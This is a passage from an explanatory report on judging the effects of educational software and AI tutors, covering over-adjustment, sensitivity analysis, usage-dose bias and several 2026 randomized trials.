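Suppose users' diligence has risen by 0.3 SD more than non-users' since school. If each SD of diligence still raises exam scores by 0.25 SD, as before, this adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 SD to the adjusted gap, however accurately the grades measured what students were like at school. Measuring students' improvement instead of their exam scores does not solve the problem, because students who became more diligent would have improved even without the tutor.

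In the Coronary Drug Project, too, most of the gap disappeared only in the re-analysis that adjusted for what happened to the men during the trial.

For the tutor, the equivalent would be to record study hours or test scores during the term, but by then using the tutor may have changed both.

### Adjusting away part of the effect

Suppose the university assigns the tutor at random, so users have no head start. The tutor raises their midterm scores by 0.20 SD and their final exam scores by 0.30 SD. The simple difference between users and non-users on the final is 0.30 SD, which correctly measures the tutor's effect.

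Now an analyst adjusts for the midterm. If each extra SD on the midterm goes with 0.6 SD on the final, then

adjusted gap = 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.18 SD

The adjustment has removed 40% of a real effect. A non-user who got 70 on the midterm is probably a stronger student than a user who needed the tutor to get 70, so comparing the two makes the tutor look less effective than it is. This over-adjustment can happen with any control that the tool may have affected, including homework grades and confidence.

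The safest controls are those measured just before students first get access to the tool. The tool can't have affected them yet, and they can reflect recent changes in motivation, though not changes that happen afterwards.

### Is 0.71 a lower bound for Phosphor?

At Dartmouth, adjusting for midterm scores reduced the gap between full use of Phosphor and no use from 1.30 to 0.71 SD. Bard calls 0.71 a lower bound because the midterm scores may already reflect learning from Phosphor, and he puts the defensible effect between the two figures.

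Over-adjustment does push the estimate down. But any head start that the midterm failed to measure pushes it up. The adjusted gap is a lower bound only if the part of the true effect that adjustment removed is at least as large as the head start it left behind. Two invented cases, both consistent with Bard's results, show the difference:

| In SDs | Midterm absorbs some of the effect | Midterm is a noisy measure of ability |
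|---|---|---|
| True effect on the final | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Users' head start | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| **Gap before adjustment** | **1.30** | **1.30** |
| Effect removed by mistake | 0.29 | 0 |
| Head start removed | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| **Gap after adjustment** | **0.71** | **0.71** |

The right-hand column uses the formula for noisy grades with a reliability of 0.70. Adjustment removes 70% of a head start of 0.84 and leaves 0.25, so a true effect of 0.46 is estimated as 0.71. This calculation doesn't include changes in motivation after the midterm.

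The timing of the course gives some reason to prefer the right-hand column. Phosphor's module reviews did not exist until after the first midterm, so passing them cannot have raised anyone's score on it. Yet the reviews account for about four-fifths of the drop in the gap after adjustment for that midterm. Bard suggests that students had already gained the benefit of the reviews by midterm time, but this is impossible for the first midterm. More likely, the students who later passed reviews were already doing better in the course.

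Some of that early lead could have come from Phosphor's lessons, since students who did the early lessons may also have passed more reviews later. But only nine of the 24 lessons came before the first midterm. The second midterm came after 17 lessons and one of the reviews, so adjusting for it could have removed more of Phosphor's effect, yet the result was again 0.71. However, the second midterm predicted the final slightly less well, so adjusting for it may have removed less of the head start.

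These problems don't show that Phosphor has no effect. For noise in the midterm alone to explain the whole estimated effect, the midterm's reliability would have to be about 0.45, which is poor for an exam. But the true effect could easily be below 0.71. Grades from before the course would have been a better control than either midterm.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a way to calculate how strong unmeasured confounders would have to be to change the conclusion. We can try it on the imaginary university because we know the true effect there is 0.10 SD. The gap was 0.40 SD before adjustment and 0.20 SD after it.

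An estimate that barely moves as controls are added can still be biased, though researchers often find such stability reassuring. Oster (2016) shows in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that a control that explains little of the outcome will hardly move the estimate, however large the bias. Her method therefore compares the change in the estimate with the change in R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains.

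In the example, R² is 3.8% with tutor use alone and 14.0% with school grades added. If the unmeasured confounders are related to use in the same way as the measured ones, a simple version of Oster's correction is

corrected effect = 0.20 − (0.40 − 0.20) × (Rmax − 14.0) / (14.0 − 3.8)

Rmax is the R² that the regression would have if it included every confounder. Nobody knows it, so Oster suggests using 1.3 times the R² with controls, which makes Rmax 18.2% here. This gives a corrected effect of 0.12 SD, close to the true effect. But if Rmax is above about 24%, the corrected effect is negative, and at 100% it is an implausible −1.5 SD.

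Oster chose 1.3 because at least 90% of the randomized results she collected from leading economics journals would survive the correction at that value. The value is not specific to exam scores, which can be much more predictable. At Dartmouth, adding the first midterm explained 38% of the variance in final exam scores that Phosphor use had not explained.

Many researchers instead report Oster's delta, which is how strong selection on unmeasured variables would have to be, relative to selection on measured ones, to make the effect zero. They usually treat a value above 1 as reassuring. With Rmax at 18.2%, delta in the example is about 2.2, so the estimate passes that threshold even though half of it is bias.

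Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found that unless researchers separately limit how large the bias can be, a delta of 1 or less is always enough to reverse the sign of the effect, even when a much larger delta is needed to make the effect exactly zero. In one study they re-examined, making the effect exactly zero required a delta of −32, but a delta of 0.586 was enough to turn a positive effect negative. Delta is also hard to interpret, because a delta of 1 can describe a confounder ten times as strongly related to both use and outcome as the measured control, or one only a tenth as strongly related.

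**The robustness value.** Cinelli and Hazlett ask what share of the remaining variation a confounder would have to explain, in both tool use and the outcome, to reduce the estimate to zero. The calculation needs only the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of people minus the number of coefficients. With f = t / √(degrees of freedom),

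robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The tutor's adjusted gap has a t-value of 3.2 with 997 degrees of freedom, so f = 0.101 and the robustness value is 0.096. A confounder that explained 9.6% of the variation left after adjustment in each of tutor use and exam scores would reduce the estimated gap to zero.

The measured controls give some idea of whether that is a lot for a confounder. School grades explain 8.7% of the variation in who uses the tutor and 10.5% of the variation in exam scores that tutor use does not explain. Another trait about as strong would be enough to eliminate the gap. The diligence in this example is weaker and accounts for half of the gap. It explains about 3.5% of the remaining variation in use and 7% in scores.

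The method applies to linear regression and covers several confounders acting together. It does not assume that measured and unmeasured variables resemble each other, but the analyst has to make some such judgment to decide whether 9.6% is plausible. The robustness value also combines two strengths into one number, so a confounder with a weaker link to use could still eliminate the estimate if its link to exam scores were strong enough.

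**The E-value.** VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, work with risk ratios, which are common in medicine. A risk ratio of 2 means that an outcome is twice as likely in one group as in another. To account for a result on its own, a hidden confounder must be linked to both the treatment and the outcome. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that could suffice if the two links were equally strong:

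E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For an effect of d standard deviations, VanderWeele and Ding suggest the approximation RR = exp(0.91 × d). This converts the tutor's estimate of 0.20 SD to a risk ratio of 1.20, which gives an E-value of 1.20 + √(1.20 × 0.20) = 1.69. The E-value for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.35. For example, if all users and 59% of non-users were diligent, and diligent students were 1.7 times as likely to do well, diligence would explain the whole gap.

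The E-value needs no assumptions about how many confounders there are or how they interact. It describes the worst case, so a confounder of that strength could explain the result but might not. If 51% of users and 30% of non-users were diligent, users would still be 1.7 times as likely to be diligent, but diligence would produce a risk ratio of only 1.12. Converting from standard deviations adds another approximation. The E-value refers to confounding that remains after the study's adjustments, so 1.7 is more reassuring in a study with good data on earlier grades than in one with only age and gender. VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for a good E-value, and they warn that it does not cover measurement error or selection bias.

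Bard reports no sensitivity analysis, but his coefficients are enough for a rough one. The adjusted gap between students who did everything and students who did nothing is 0.71 SD, with an E-value of 3.2. That looks robust to unmeasured confounding, but these two groups probably also differ a lot in diligence. The gap between the median student and a non-user is 0.30 SD, with a lower E-value of 2.0.

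Bard's adjusted coefficient for lessons is 1.8 times its standard error, with about 134 degrees of freedom. This gives a robustness value of roughly 14%, whichever two students are compared, though the figure is approximate because his regression was not an ordinary linear one. To reduce the coefficient to zero, a confounder would need a correlation of about 0.38 with both lessons completed and final exam scores, after allowing for reviews and the midterm. Time spent studying in the weeks before the final could plausibly be that strong a confounder. Even without a confounder, the 95% confidence interval for the lessons' effect includes zero.

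## What goes wrong when a study counts only students who used a program as recommended?

Makers of math practice software for schools usually recommend a weekly amount of practice, such as 30 minutes, and report the gains of students who reached it. OneTutor's slides similarly singled out "active users". Most of the school programs are simpler than an AI tutor. They set problems, mark the answers and offer hints or videos. But American schools have used them for years, and their usage logs cover hundreds of thousands of children.

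### The 5 percent problem

In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), an essay in Education Next, Laurence Holt asks why American math scores haven't risen if so many programs report large gains. His main example is MAP Accelerator, a version of Khan Academy that chooses what each student practices based on their results on MAP Growth, a standardized test. Khan Academy reported an effect of 0.26 SD for the 4.7% of students in the sample who practiced at least 30 minutes a week. Holt compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 of them didn't take it as prescribed.

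The share of students who practice as much as recommended varies between programs. In i-Ready, another math program, about 60% of the youngest students and about 40% of middle school students met the recommended practice time, according to Education Next's *The Practice Problem* (2025).

Holt cites similar effects for three other programs, each time for students who used the program as recommended. The comparisons behind the figures differ a good deal:

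| Program | Effect Holt cites | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.26 SD | At least 30 minutes a week against under 15 minutes, without non-users |
| DreamBox | 0.20 SD | No group of recommended users; apparently a projection from lower use |
| i-Ready | 0.22 SD | Holt doesn't name the comparison group |
| IXL | 0.14 SD | Holt doesn't name the comparison group |

The Khan Academy figure comes from three of its own researchers, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, in *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*. They studied 181,359 students in the pandemic year 2020–21, of whom 41% never used the program. The researchers excluded these students because they already differed from the other students before the year began, and some may have had no computer or internet access.

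It was sensible not to compare users with non-users. In THE Journal's *NWEA Study* (2022), heavy users in three grades were about 1.7 to 2.4 points above the growth expected before the pandemic, while non-users fell 2 to 4 points short. Comparing the two groups would have made any harm the pandemic did to children who couldn't get online look like a benefit of the software.

The original report on DreamBox has no group that used the program as recommended. The Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard University (2016) studied nearly 3,000 students a year in a Maryland district and a network of California charter schools. DreamBox recommended 60 to 90 minutes a week, but students averaged only 35 to 44 minutes in the weeks they used it. The researchers fitted a line relating hours of use to test scores, adjusting for earlier scores. In California the slope was 0.012 SD per hour, or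 0.097 SD for the average student's 8.1 hours a year. Doubling the hours gives 0.19 SD, which is probably where the 0.20 comes from. In Maryland, doubling the average use gives only 0.07 SD.

Discovery Education, which owns DreamBox, makes a projection of this kind in *Harvard Study Suggests DreamBox Math Impact on Student Learning Outcomes*. It tells schools that 60 minutes a week would bring a gain of 7.5 points, which is about 0.19 SD if these are percentile points, as in the Harvard report.

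*The Impact of i-Ready Personalized Instruction with Fidelity* (2022), a later evaluation by the Center for Research and Reform in Education, compared students who met the usage target with students who took i-Ready's diagnostic test but had no access to its lessons. The comparison students hadn't turned the lessons down, which is an advantage over most studies of this kind, but the study still counted only users who met the target. A review published by the National Education Policy Center describes a study that found a much smaller benefit, with students who used i-Ready only 0.04 SD ahead in math after two years.

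### Who reaches the recommended dose?

Healthy-user bias could easily be strongest among the heaviest users. Holt cites a study of the program Zearn in Washington, DC, in which the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from high-income areas, and less likely to be considered at risk. In another Zearn study, heavy users were more likely to believe they could get better at math. The researchers concluded that the program had strengthened this belief, but students who already held it may have practiced more.

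Khan Academy's heavy users, however, were slightly more likely than the whole sample to attend high-poverty schools (56% against 52%) and less likely to be white (29% against 34%). Students' minutes also depended largely on their teacher, school and district. Grimaldi and colleagues found that these accounted for 57% of the variation, and the Harvard researchers also found more than half for DreamBox. A child who reaches 30 minutes a week probably has a teacher who sets aside class time for it. The head start may then come from the class, because a teacher organized enough to do that every week may also be better at explaining fractions.

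Khan Academy's data contain a direct sign of a head start. Students who used the math software more also improved more in reading, which math practice should hardly affect. Grimaldi and colleagues therefore subtracted the reading gap from the math gap:

0.26 SD = (heavy users' math growth − light users' math growth) − (heavy users' reading growth − light users' reading growth)

This removes anything that helps equally in both subjects, such as parents who supervise homework. Holt doesn't mention the correction, so his essay understates how well the 0.26 is protected against healthy-user bias. But as Grimaldi and colleagues acknowledge, the subtraction doesn't remove anything specific to math. A good math teacher is one example.

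### What 0.26 SD for a few students means for everyone

Suppose that 0.26 SD is exactly right for the heavy users. If nobody else gained anything, the average effect over all the students is

0.047 × 0.26 = 0.012 SD

Grimaldi and colleagues also estimated a gain of 0.15 SD for the additional 9% of the sample who practiced 15 to 29 minutes a week. Including these students raises the average gain across the whole sample to about 0.026 SD. A district that bought the program expecting 0.26 SD across all its schools would get about a tenth of that.

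This dilution does not bias the estimate, but the district needs the intention-to-treat effect instead, which depends on how many students reach the dose. If half of them did, and each gained 0.22 SD, the average gain across all students would be at least 0.11 SD.

### Only students who keep going can reach a target

A yearly usage target also sorts students by whether they gave up. Epidemiologists call the underlying problem immortal time, a period in which nobody in one group can have died, because anyone who died would have been counted in the other group. Suissa's patients had such a period because they had to survive until their first prescription to count as users. Similarly, students who give up before reaching the usage target are counted in the group that missed it.

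Suppose 100 students start practicing for 30 minutes a week on a program that teaches them nothing. In week 10, 30 of them get discouraged, stop working on math altogether and finish the year 0.5 SD behind the rest. A study that requires 18 weeks of use counts the other 70 as recommended users and puts the 30 who quit in the comparison group. The useless program appears to raise scores by 0.5 SD. If the two groups were alike in September, adjusting for their grades and motivation at that point wouldn't correct the error, even with perfect data.

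i-Ready's target has this form. Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates research on school programs, gives it as an average of 30 minutes a week over at least 18 weeks. Khan Academy's measure is less exposed, because it averages minutes over the weeks between the fall and spring tests and covers only students who took both. Students who left before the spring test are therefore in neither group. But a student who gives up in November and stays at the school still ends the year among the light users.

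A study can avoid this by comparing students from the same date, when all of them are still studying, and counting whatever happens afterwards. Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025), in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, did this at Massey University in New Zealand. Each day, a machine-learning model there estimates how likely each student is to complete a degree, and support staff use the estimates to decide whom to phone, text or email. The study covers 1,859 students whom staff supported between 2022 and 2024.

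A student who gets support in August is normally still studying then, but some of the students who got no support had stopped in May while remaining enrolled. Comparing the two groups would make the phone calls look effective even if they had no effect. So for each supported student, the researchers looked for up to two unsupported students in the same program with a similar estimated chance of completing the degree, using the estimate from the month before the contact. The model behind these estimates uses daily activity in the online course pages, so a student's estimate falls sharply when that activity stops. A student who stopped in May would therefore be a poor match for one who was still active in July.

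The researchers then calculated a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines propensity scores with a regression that predicts the outcome. In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either model is correct, provided there are no unmeasured confounders. Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year than their matches (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34).

Another result suggests that the supported students still had a head start. Over all their years at the university, they had failed 3.6 fewer courses than their matches. Most students received support in only one year, and that year accounts for just 0.78 of the difference, so much of the rest probably existed before anyone contacted them. Students also counted as unsupported only if they received no support from 2022 through 2024, so later events still influenced who was in the comparison group. Matching students at the same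 date can exclude those who have already left, but it doesn't make the remaining students alike.

### Measuring the class instead of the student

In *Elevating Math Scores* (2023), Khan Academy described its own 2020–21 results as "only weak causal evidence." It then compared 102,446 students with themselves a year earlier. Each extra hour of practice was associated with 0.018 standard deviations more growth in math. This comparison controls for traits that stay the same from year to year, but not for a student becoming more diligent. Fewer than 1% of students increased their practice by 18 hours, the amount Khan Academy used to illustrate a large gain.

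Eames, Brunskill and colleagues went further in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (PNAS, 2026) by ignoring the student's own minutes of use. Their data cover three years and include 490,000 observations of 214,000 students and 11,000 teachers, according to a passage quoted in On EdTech's *Interesting reads this week* (2026).

In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Yamkovenko explains the method, which he helped develop. In a class of 30, each student's usage figure is the average of the other 29 students' usage. If she becomes more diligent, her own minutes rise but this figure stays the same. The regression also gives every student and every teacher a separate baseline, which removes lasting differences among students and among teachers. The estimate then comes mainly from comparing years when the same teacher's classes practiced more with years when they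 practiced less, and partly from students who move to a class that practices more. The class average includes students who hardly logged in, so the method avoids counting only those who reached a target.

In a class that practiced for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, math scores were 0.031 SD higher than with no practice. That is 0.0047 SD per hour. Over a school year of 36 weeks, 30 minutes a week comes to 18 hours, so

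18 × 0.0047 = 0.085 SD

which is also what Eames and colleagues project. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. It is close to the headline effects of 0.06 and 0.08 SD that Khan Academy cites from a randomized trial of its platform in math intervention, meaning extra help for students below grade level.

The newer estimate of 0.085 is about a third of the earlier 0.26, but much of the difference comes from the units. The 0.26 is in SDs of growth, which measure how much students' progress over a year varies, and students differ less in a year's progress than in their scores. On the same test in the Harvard study's Maryland schools, growth had an SD of about 7.5 points and scores had an SD of about 15. At that rate, 0.26 SD of growth is roughly 0.13 SD of scores, and the newer estimate is about two-thirds of that. The remaining third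 can't simply be attributed to healthy-user bias, because the two studies also cover different years and somewhat different doses.

The same conversion turns the 0.018 per hour from Khan Academy's year-over-year comparison into 0.009, nearly twice the estimate based on classmates. We would expect a higher estimate if students who increase their practice also change in other ways, though the samples differ here too.

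Eames and colleagues can't rule out that something else improved in the years when a teacher used Khan Academy more. Yamkovenko describes three checks. Changes in use were similar among teachers at the same school, which suggests that school policy caused many of them. Changes in math practice were unrelated to reading scores. Using the school's average instead of the class's gave essentially the same result.

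These checks make it less likely that a general improvement in teaching explains the results, but a change confined to math could pass all of them. If a school adopted a better math textbook the same year it started promoting Khan Academy, use would rise across the school and math scores would go up, while reading scores would stay the same.

The study also has close ties to Khan Academy. Two of its five authors, Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz, work there, and Emma Brunskill of Stanford sits on its research advisory board, according to an editor's note in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*. The *Replication Package* (2025) contains the code but not the data, which belong to Khan Academy and the publisher of the MAP Growth test, though outsiders can request access. Still, the result is much less flattering than the figure Khan Academy had already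 published, which counts in the study's favor.

### Practice does cause learning

The software may still help students learn. Holt quotes Ken Koedinger, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who says there is solid evidence that the amount of practice directly affects learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* offers some support from more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry courseware at two-year colleges. Students with weak math preparation started out knowing less, but they learned at nearly the same rate as the others. This weakens the version of the healthy-user argument in which heavy users do better because they learn faster from the same practice, but it doesn't address whether they also study more elsewhere.

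Experiments give more direct evidence. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krisakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, report a trial in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Supervised support raised Khan Academy use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week and math scores by almost half an SD. The extra minutes alone probably don't explain the gain. Even over 40 weeks they add up to about 27 hours, which would raise scores by 0.13 SD at the rate Eames and colleagues found. Supervision may have made the practice more productive, or an hour of practice may raise scores more in those schools.

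The Center for Education Policy Research made one comparison in which students had little choice about using DreamBox, because the Maryland district had put the program in some schools and not others. Students in classes that used it scored 0.048 SD higher on MAP Growth than similar students in schools without it, after an average of 7.1 hours, or about 0.007 SD per hour. The center also cites an earlier randomized trial in the California schools, where students gained 5.5 percentile points for 21.8 hours of use, or about 0.006 SD per hour. What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, found that this trial met its standards without reservations. Both rates are close to the 0.0047 SD per hour that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy, so a small benefit per hour seems quite believable.

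Less evidence supports the idea that students benefit only once they reach a recommended dose. Khan Academy chose 30 minutes a week partly because it fits into one class period. Brunskill had expected students to need a minimum amount of practice before they gained anything, but she and her colleagues found roughly equal gains per hour over the range they observed, from zero to about 30 hours a year. Holt's "5 percent" therefore understates how many students benefit, since light users also gain a little.

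More practice may not keep producing gains at the same rate. *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) found that going from no computer practice to a low dose helped, while going from a low dose to a higher one made no difference or even did harm compared with traditional work. In an Arlington trial that coached teachers to use Khan Academy, the full sample showed no significant effect, although grades 3 to 6 did gain (Overdeck Family Foundation, *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*). High practice time was linked to larger gains only in a follow-up analysis, where practice time was not randomly assigned.

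Evidence that practice helps also doesn't show that a particular product helps. Holt suggests that the students who do well with these programs might do equally well with pencil and paper, and comparing them with students who practiced less can't test that.

### What the federal evidence tiers accept

The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal school law, sorts evidence for school programs into tiers. Tier 1, "strong", requires a well-designed experiment. Tier 2, "moderate", requires a well-designed quasi-experiment, in which researchers construct a comparison group without randomly assigning the program. Tier 3, "promising", accepts a well-designed correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias. Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains* puts Khan Academy's 2022 comparison of heavier and lighter users in Tier 3 and the study by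 Eames and colleagues in Tier 2.

A vendor can therefore meet a federal standard by comparing heavy and light users. For example, Discovery Education's *DreamBox Math Drives Higher Achievement for K-5 Students in Large California District* (2025) is labeled as Level III evidence. In kindergarten to grade 2, students who completed more than five lessons a week averaged at the 58th percentile, and those who completed two or fewer averaged at the 48th. In grades 3 to 5, the averages were the 50th and the 43rd. The word "drives" in the title makes a causal claim that a study at this level can't establish by itself.

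A Tier 3 rating means that users did better after some statistical adjustment, which need not account for motivation or the quality of the teacher. Holt adds that the federal rules for spending on low-performing schools set a minimum number of students for the evidence but don't say what share of all students they must represent, so a study of the most active 5% can qualify if it is large enough. Unmeasured differences can also remain in a study rated Tier 2, or "moderate." Evidence for ESSA gave that rating to an i-Ready study that matched users with other students on achievement and demographics. A district can learn more by asking the vendor for the average result of all students who had a license, including those who never logged in, along with results from similar schools that didn't have the program.

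## What do randomized trials of AI tutors find?

Four large randomized trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026, and their findings differ. Middle school students in Tennessee gained up to 0.08 SD a year, students at 19 universities gained 0.32 SD, and students in Sierra Leone gained 0.26 SD. In a comparison of sections of the same course at the University of Maryland, grades fell by 0.37 SD. Each trial assigned the tool to classes at random, so keener students choosing to use it can't explain the results. The trials differ in how students used the tool and in what the comparison classes did instead.

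### Khan Academy with an AI tutor in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The schools hold daily remedial math sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for students below grade level, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its AI tutor. Of the 53 school-grade combinations in the trial, 28 got the program. Khanmigo is a chat window beside the exercises that gives students hints and questions rather than answers. Attendance was compulsory, so students didn't have to be keen to end up practicing.

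The other grades continued their usual remedial sessions, which used software in 14 of the 18 schools, most commonly an adaptive practice program called Waggle. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with a mixture of worksheets, small-group teaching and other software. To isolate Khanmigo's effect, the researchers would have needed another set of grades using Khan Academy with the tutor switched off.

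Students in the program averaged about 30 minutes of Khan Academy a week. Their scores on MAP Growth, the test used in the Khan Academy studies above, rose slightly more than those of the other grades:

| School year | Effect on math scores, in SDs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Both years | 0.062 | −0.01 to 0.13 |

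The effect was larger in the second year, possibly because students practiced nearly twice as many hours, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size between the years (p = 0.61). In the preregistered analysis, the program raised scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The p-value is 0.039 by the usual calculation and 0.051 by a method better suited to so few groups. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

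### From 0.08 to 0.14

Oreopoulos and Low also give a figure of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. It comes from the same data as the 0.084. Students leave the remedial sessions once their scores are high enough, and in the second year the students in the program's grades spent only 61% of their terms in the sessions. The 0.084 averages over the time in the sessions and the time after leaving. If students benefited only while they were attending, the effect of attending all year is

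0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

The statistics example used the same division to turn the effect of an offer into an effect on users. Here, too, the division needs an assumption, that students keep no benefit after they leave. This is doubtful, because a student who learned fractions in the fall may still do better in the spring. Oreopoulos and Low therefore treat the higher figure as an upper bound if benefits last after students leave. Dividing also widens the confidence interval, which now runs from about 0.01 to 0.27.

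Dropping the students who leave and studying only those still in the sessions can make an effective program look worse than it is. Suppose students leave when they reach a score of 50. The program lifts some students from 48 to 51, and they leave. Similar students in the other grades stay at 48 and remain in the sessions. Dropping the leavers would remove the students the program helped most but keep their counterparts in the comparison group. Adjusting for starting scores would not fix this, because among students who started at 48, those who responded to the program are the ones missing.

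The researchers therefore kept every student in the sample from the first remedial term onwards, including the 40% who had left the sessions by the final term. Excluding the leavers would have made the two groups less comparable. In the full sample, students in the program started each term 0.04 SD behind the comparison students, a gap that chance could explain, but those still attending started 0.09 SD behind (p = 0.005). Excluding the leavers hardly changed the estimated effect, though the researchers could not have known that in advance.

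As students who no longer needed help left a remedial tutor, its active accounts would increasingly belong to those who still did. This would make the tutor look worse in usage data, whereas dropout among discouraged students makes an ordinary tutor look better.

### How much tutoring did Khanmigo do?

Message records for 563 students in the second year show that 96% tried the chat. But the median student used it on one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, where a session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of the messages students sent during exercises, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that keeps asking questions will get many bare answers, so they aren't necessarily a sign of laziness.

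Because students talked so little with Khanmigo, most of the gain probably came from practice. Each hour on the platform raised scores by 0.0072 SD, compared with the 0.0047 SD that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The confidence interval for the 0.0072 estimate runs from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor may have contributed nothing or quite a lot.

Oreopoulos and Low then did what an analyst at a software company would do. Looking only at students in the program, they related math scores at the end of each term to the number of chats per week, adjusting for the score at the start of the term. They repeated this with the number of skills per week that a student had brought to proficiency on Khan Academy:

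| Included in the regression | SD per weekly chat | SD per skill mastered per week |
|---|---|---|
| Chats only | 0.006 | – |
| Skills only | – | 0.015 |
| Both | −0.001 | 0.015 |

The number of Khanmigo chats alone predicts slightly higher scores, by 0.01 SD at the average of 1.7 chats a week. This association disappears when the regression includes skills mastered. Students who chatted more also mastered more skills, so an analyst whose only usage data was the chat log would have credited the chats with the higher scores.

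The chats may still have been useful. If talking to Khanmigo helped students master skills, adjusting for skills removes part of its effect. The figure for skills, like the lesson completions at Dartmouth, also partly measures how good students already were. Oreopoulos and Low present these regressions as descriptive because nobody randomly assigned how much students chatted.

### Lower grades at Maryland

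In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. The university's Virtual Study Assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and draws on materials the instructor selects. It was optional, like most of the university tutors discussed earlier. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose whose students would get access. Fifteen of the 30 instructors got the assistant, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

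Among sections of the same course, those with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 SD lower than those without. Recorded participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The October abstract gave no grade estimate for the full sample. A later version for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades in the full sample were 0.29 SD lower, with P < 0.10. By convention, this means P was not below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a 95% confidence interval would include no effect. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

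Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it harmed those students and left the others alone, its average effect on users was

−0.29 / 0.15 = −1.9 SD

which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile. The drop in participation was similarly large in the full sample, and dividing 0.90 by 0.15 gives a loss of 6 SD. Neither figure is believable. Even if the assistant had cost each user a very damaging 0.5 SD, that would account for only 0.075 of the 0.29.

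Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes essentially this objection. He notes that about 40% of the users had only one session, and he would expect so little use to have an effect near zero. He thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings on this ground alone. He also objects to calling the treatment tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term.

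Access to the assistant could have lowered grades even if students never opened it. A newsletter post by L O L G O P (2026), *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, says the NBER version found lower grades even among students who never used the assistant, and suggests that its presence made AI seem more expected or permissible. Students might then have used ChatGPT more for their coursework. Instructors might also have taught differently once the assistant was on the course page. Either would be a real effect of offering the assistant and a good reason for a university to hesitate, but would be weak evidence about whether students learn from using it.

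Chance is a more mundane possibility. The trial has thousands of students, but it randomized instructors, and some instructors give higher grades than others. Suppose instructors' average grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 student SDs. The difference between two random groups of 15 instructors would then have a standard error of

0.4 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.15 SD

and a gap of 0.29 in one direction or the other would turn up about once in 20 trials of a useless tool. Grouping instructors by course reduces this problem, though two people teaching the same course can still mark differently. They can also differ in how many quizzes and discussions they put online, which directly affects recorded participation.

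The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who requested and co-wrote the study, said "We don't have clear findings from the study," according to Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. The wider rollout is on hold. The trial compared courses with access to the assistant against courses without it, and most students in both groups never used the assistant. Palmer incorrectly describes the trial as comparing users with non-users, which would have reintroduced the problems of self-selection.

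### Gains at 19 universities and in Sierra Leone

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build the AI tools they thought would help their own students. With technical support from the research team, instructors built coaching agents, exam practice and role-play with simulated clients, among other tools. The trial covers 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly assigned each class to introduce its tools immediately or a term later.

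The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI, typically on paper under supervision. They calculated how each class's results changed from earlier runs of the same class, then compared the changes in classes with and without AI, a method called difference-in-differences. If exam averages rise from 70 to 74 in classes with AI and from 72 to 73 in the others, the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between instructors, including how strictly they mark, which is useful when there are so few instructors.

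Scores rose by 0.32 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Weighting every class equally gives a gain of 0.26 SD. Li and colleagues found no clear change in engagement. The estimate was −0.07 SD, much smaller than Maryland's drop of 0.90.

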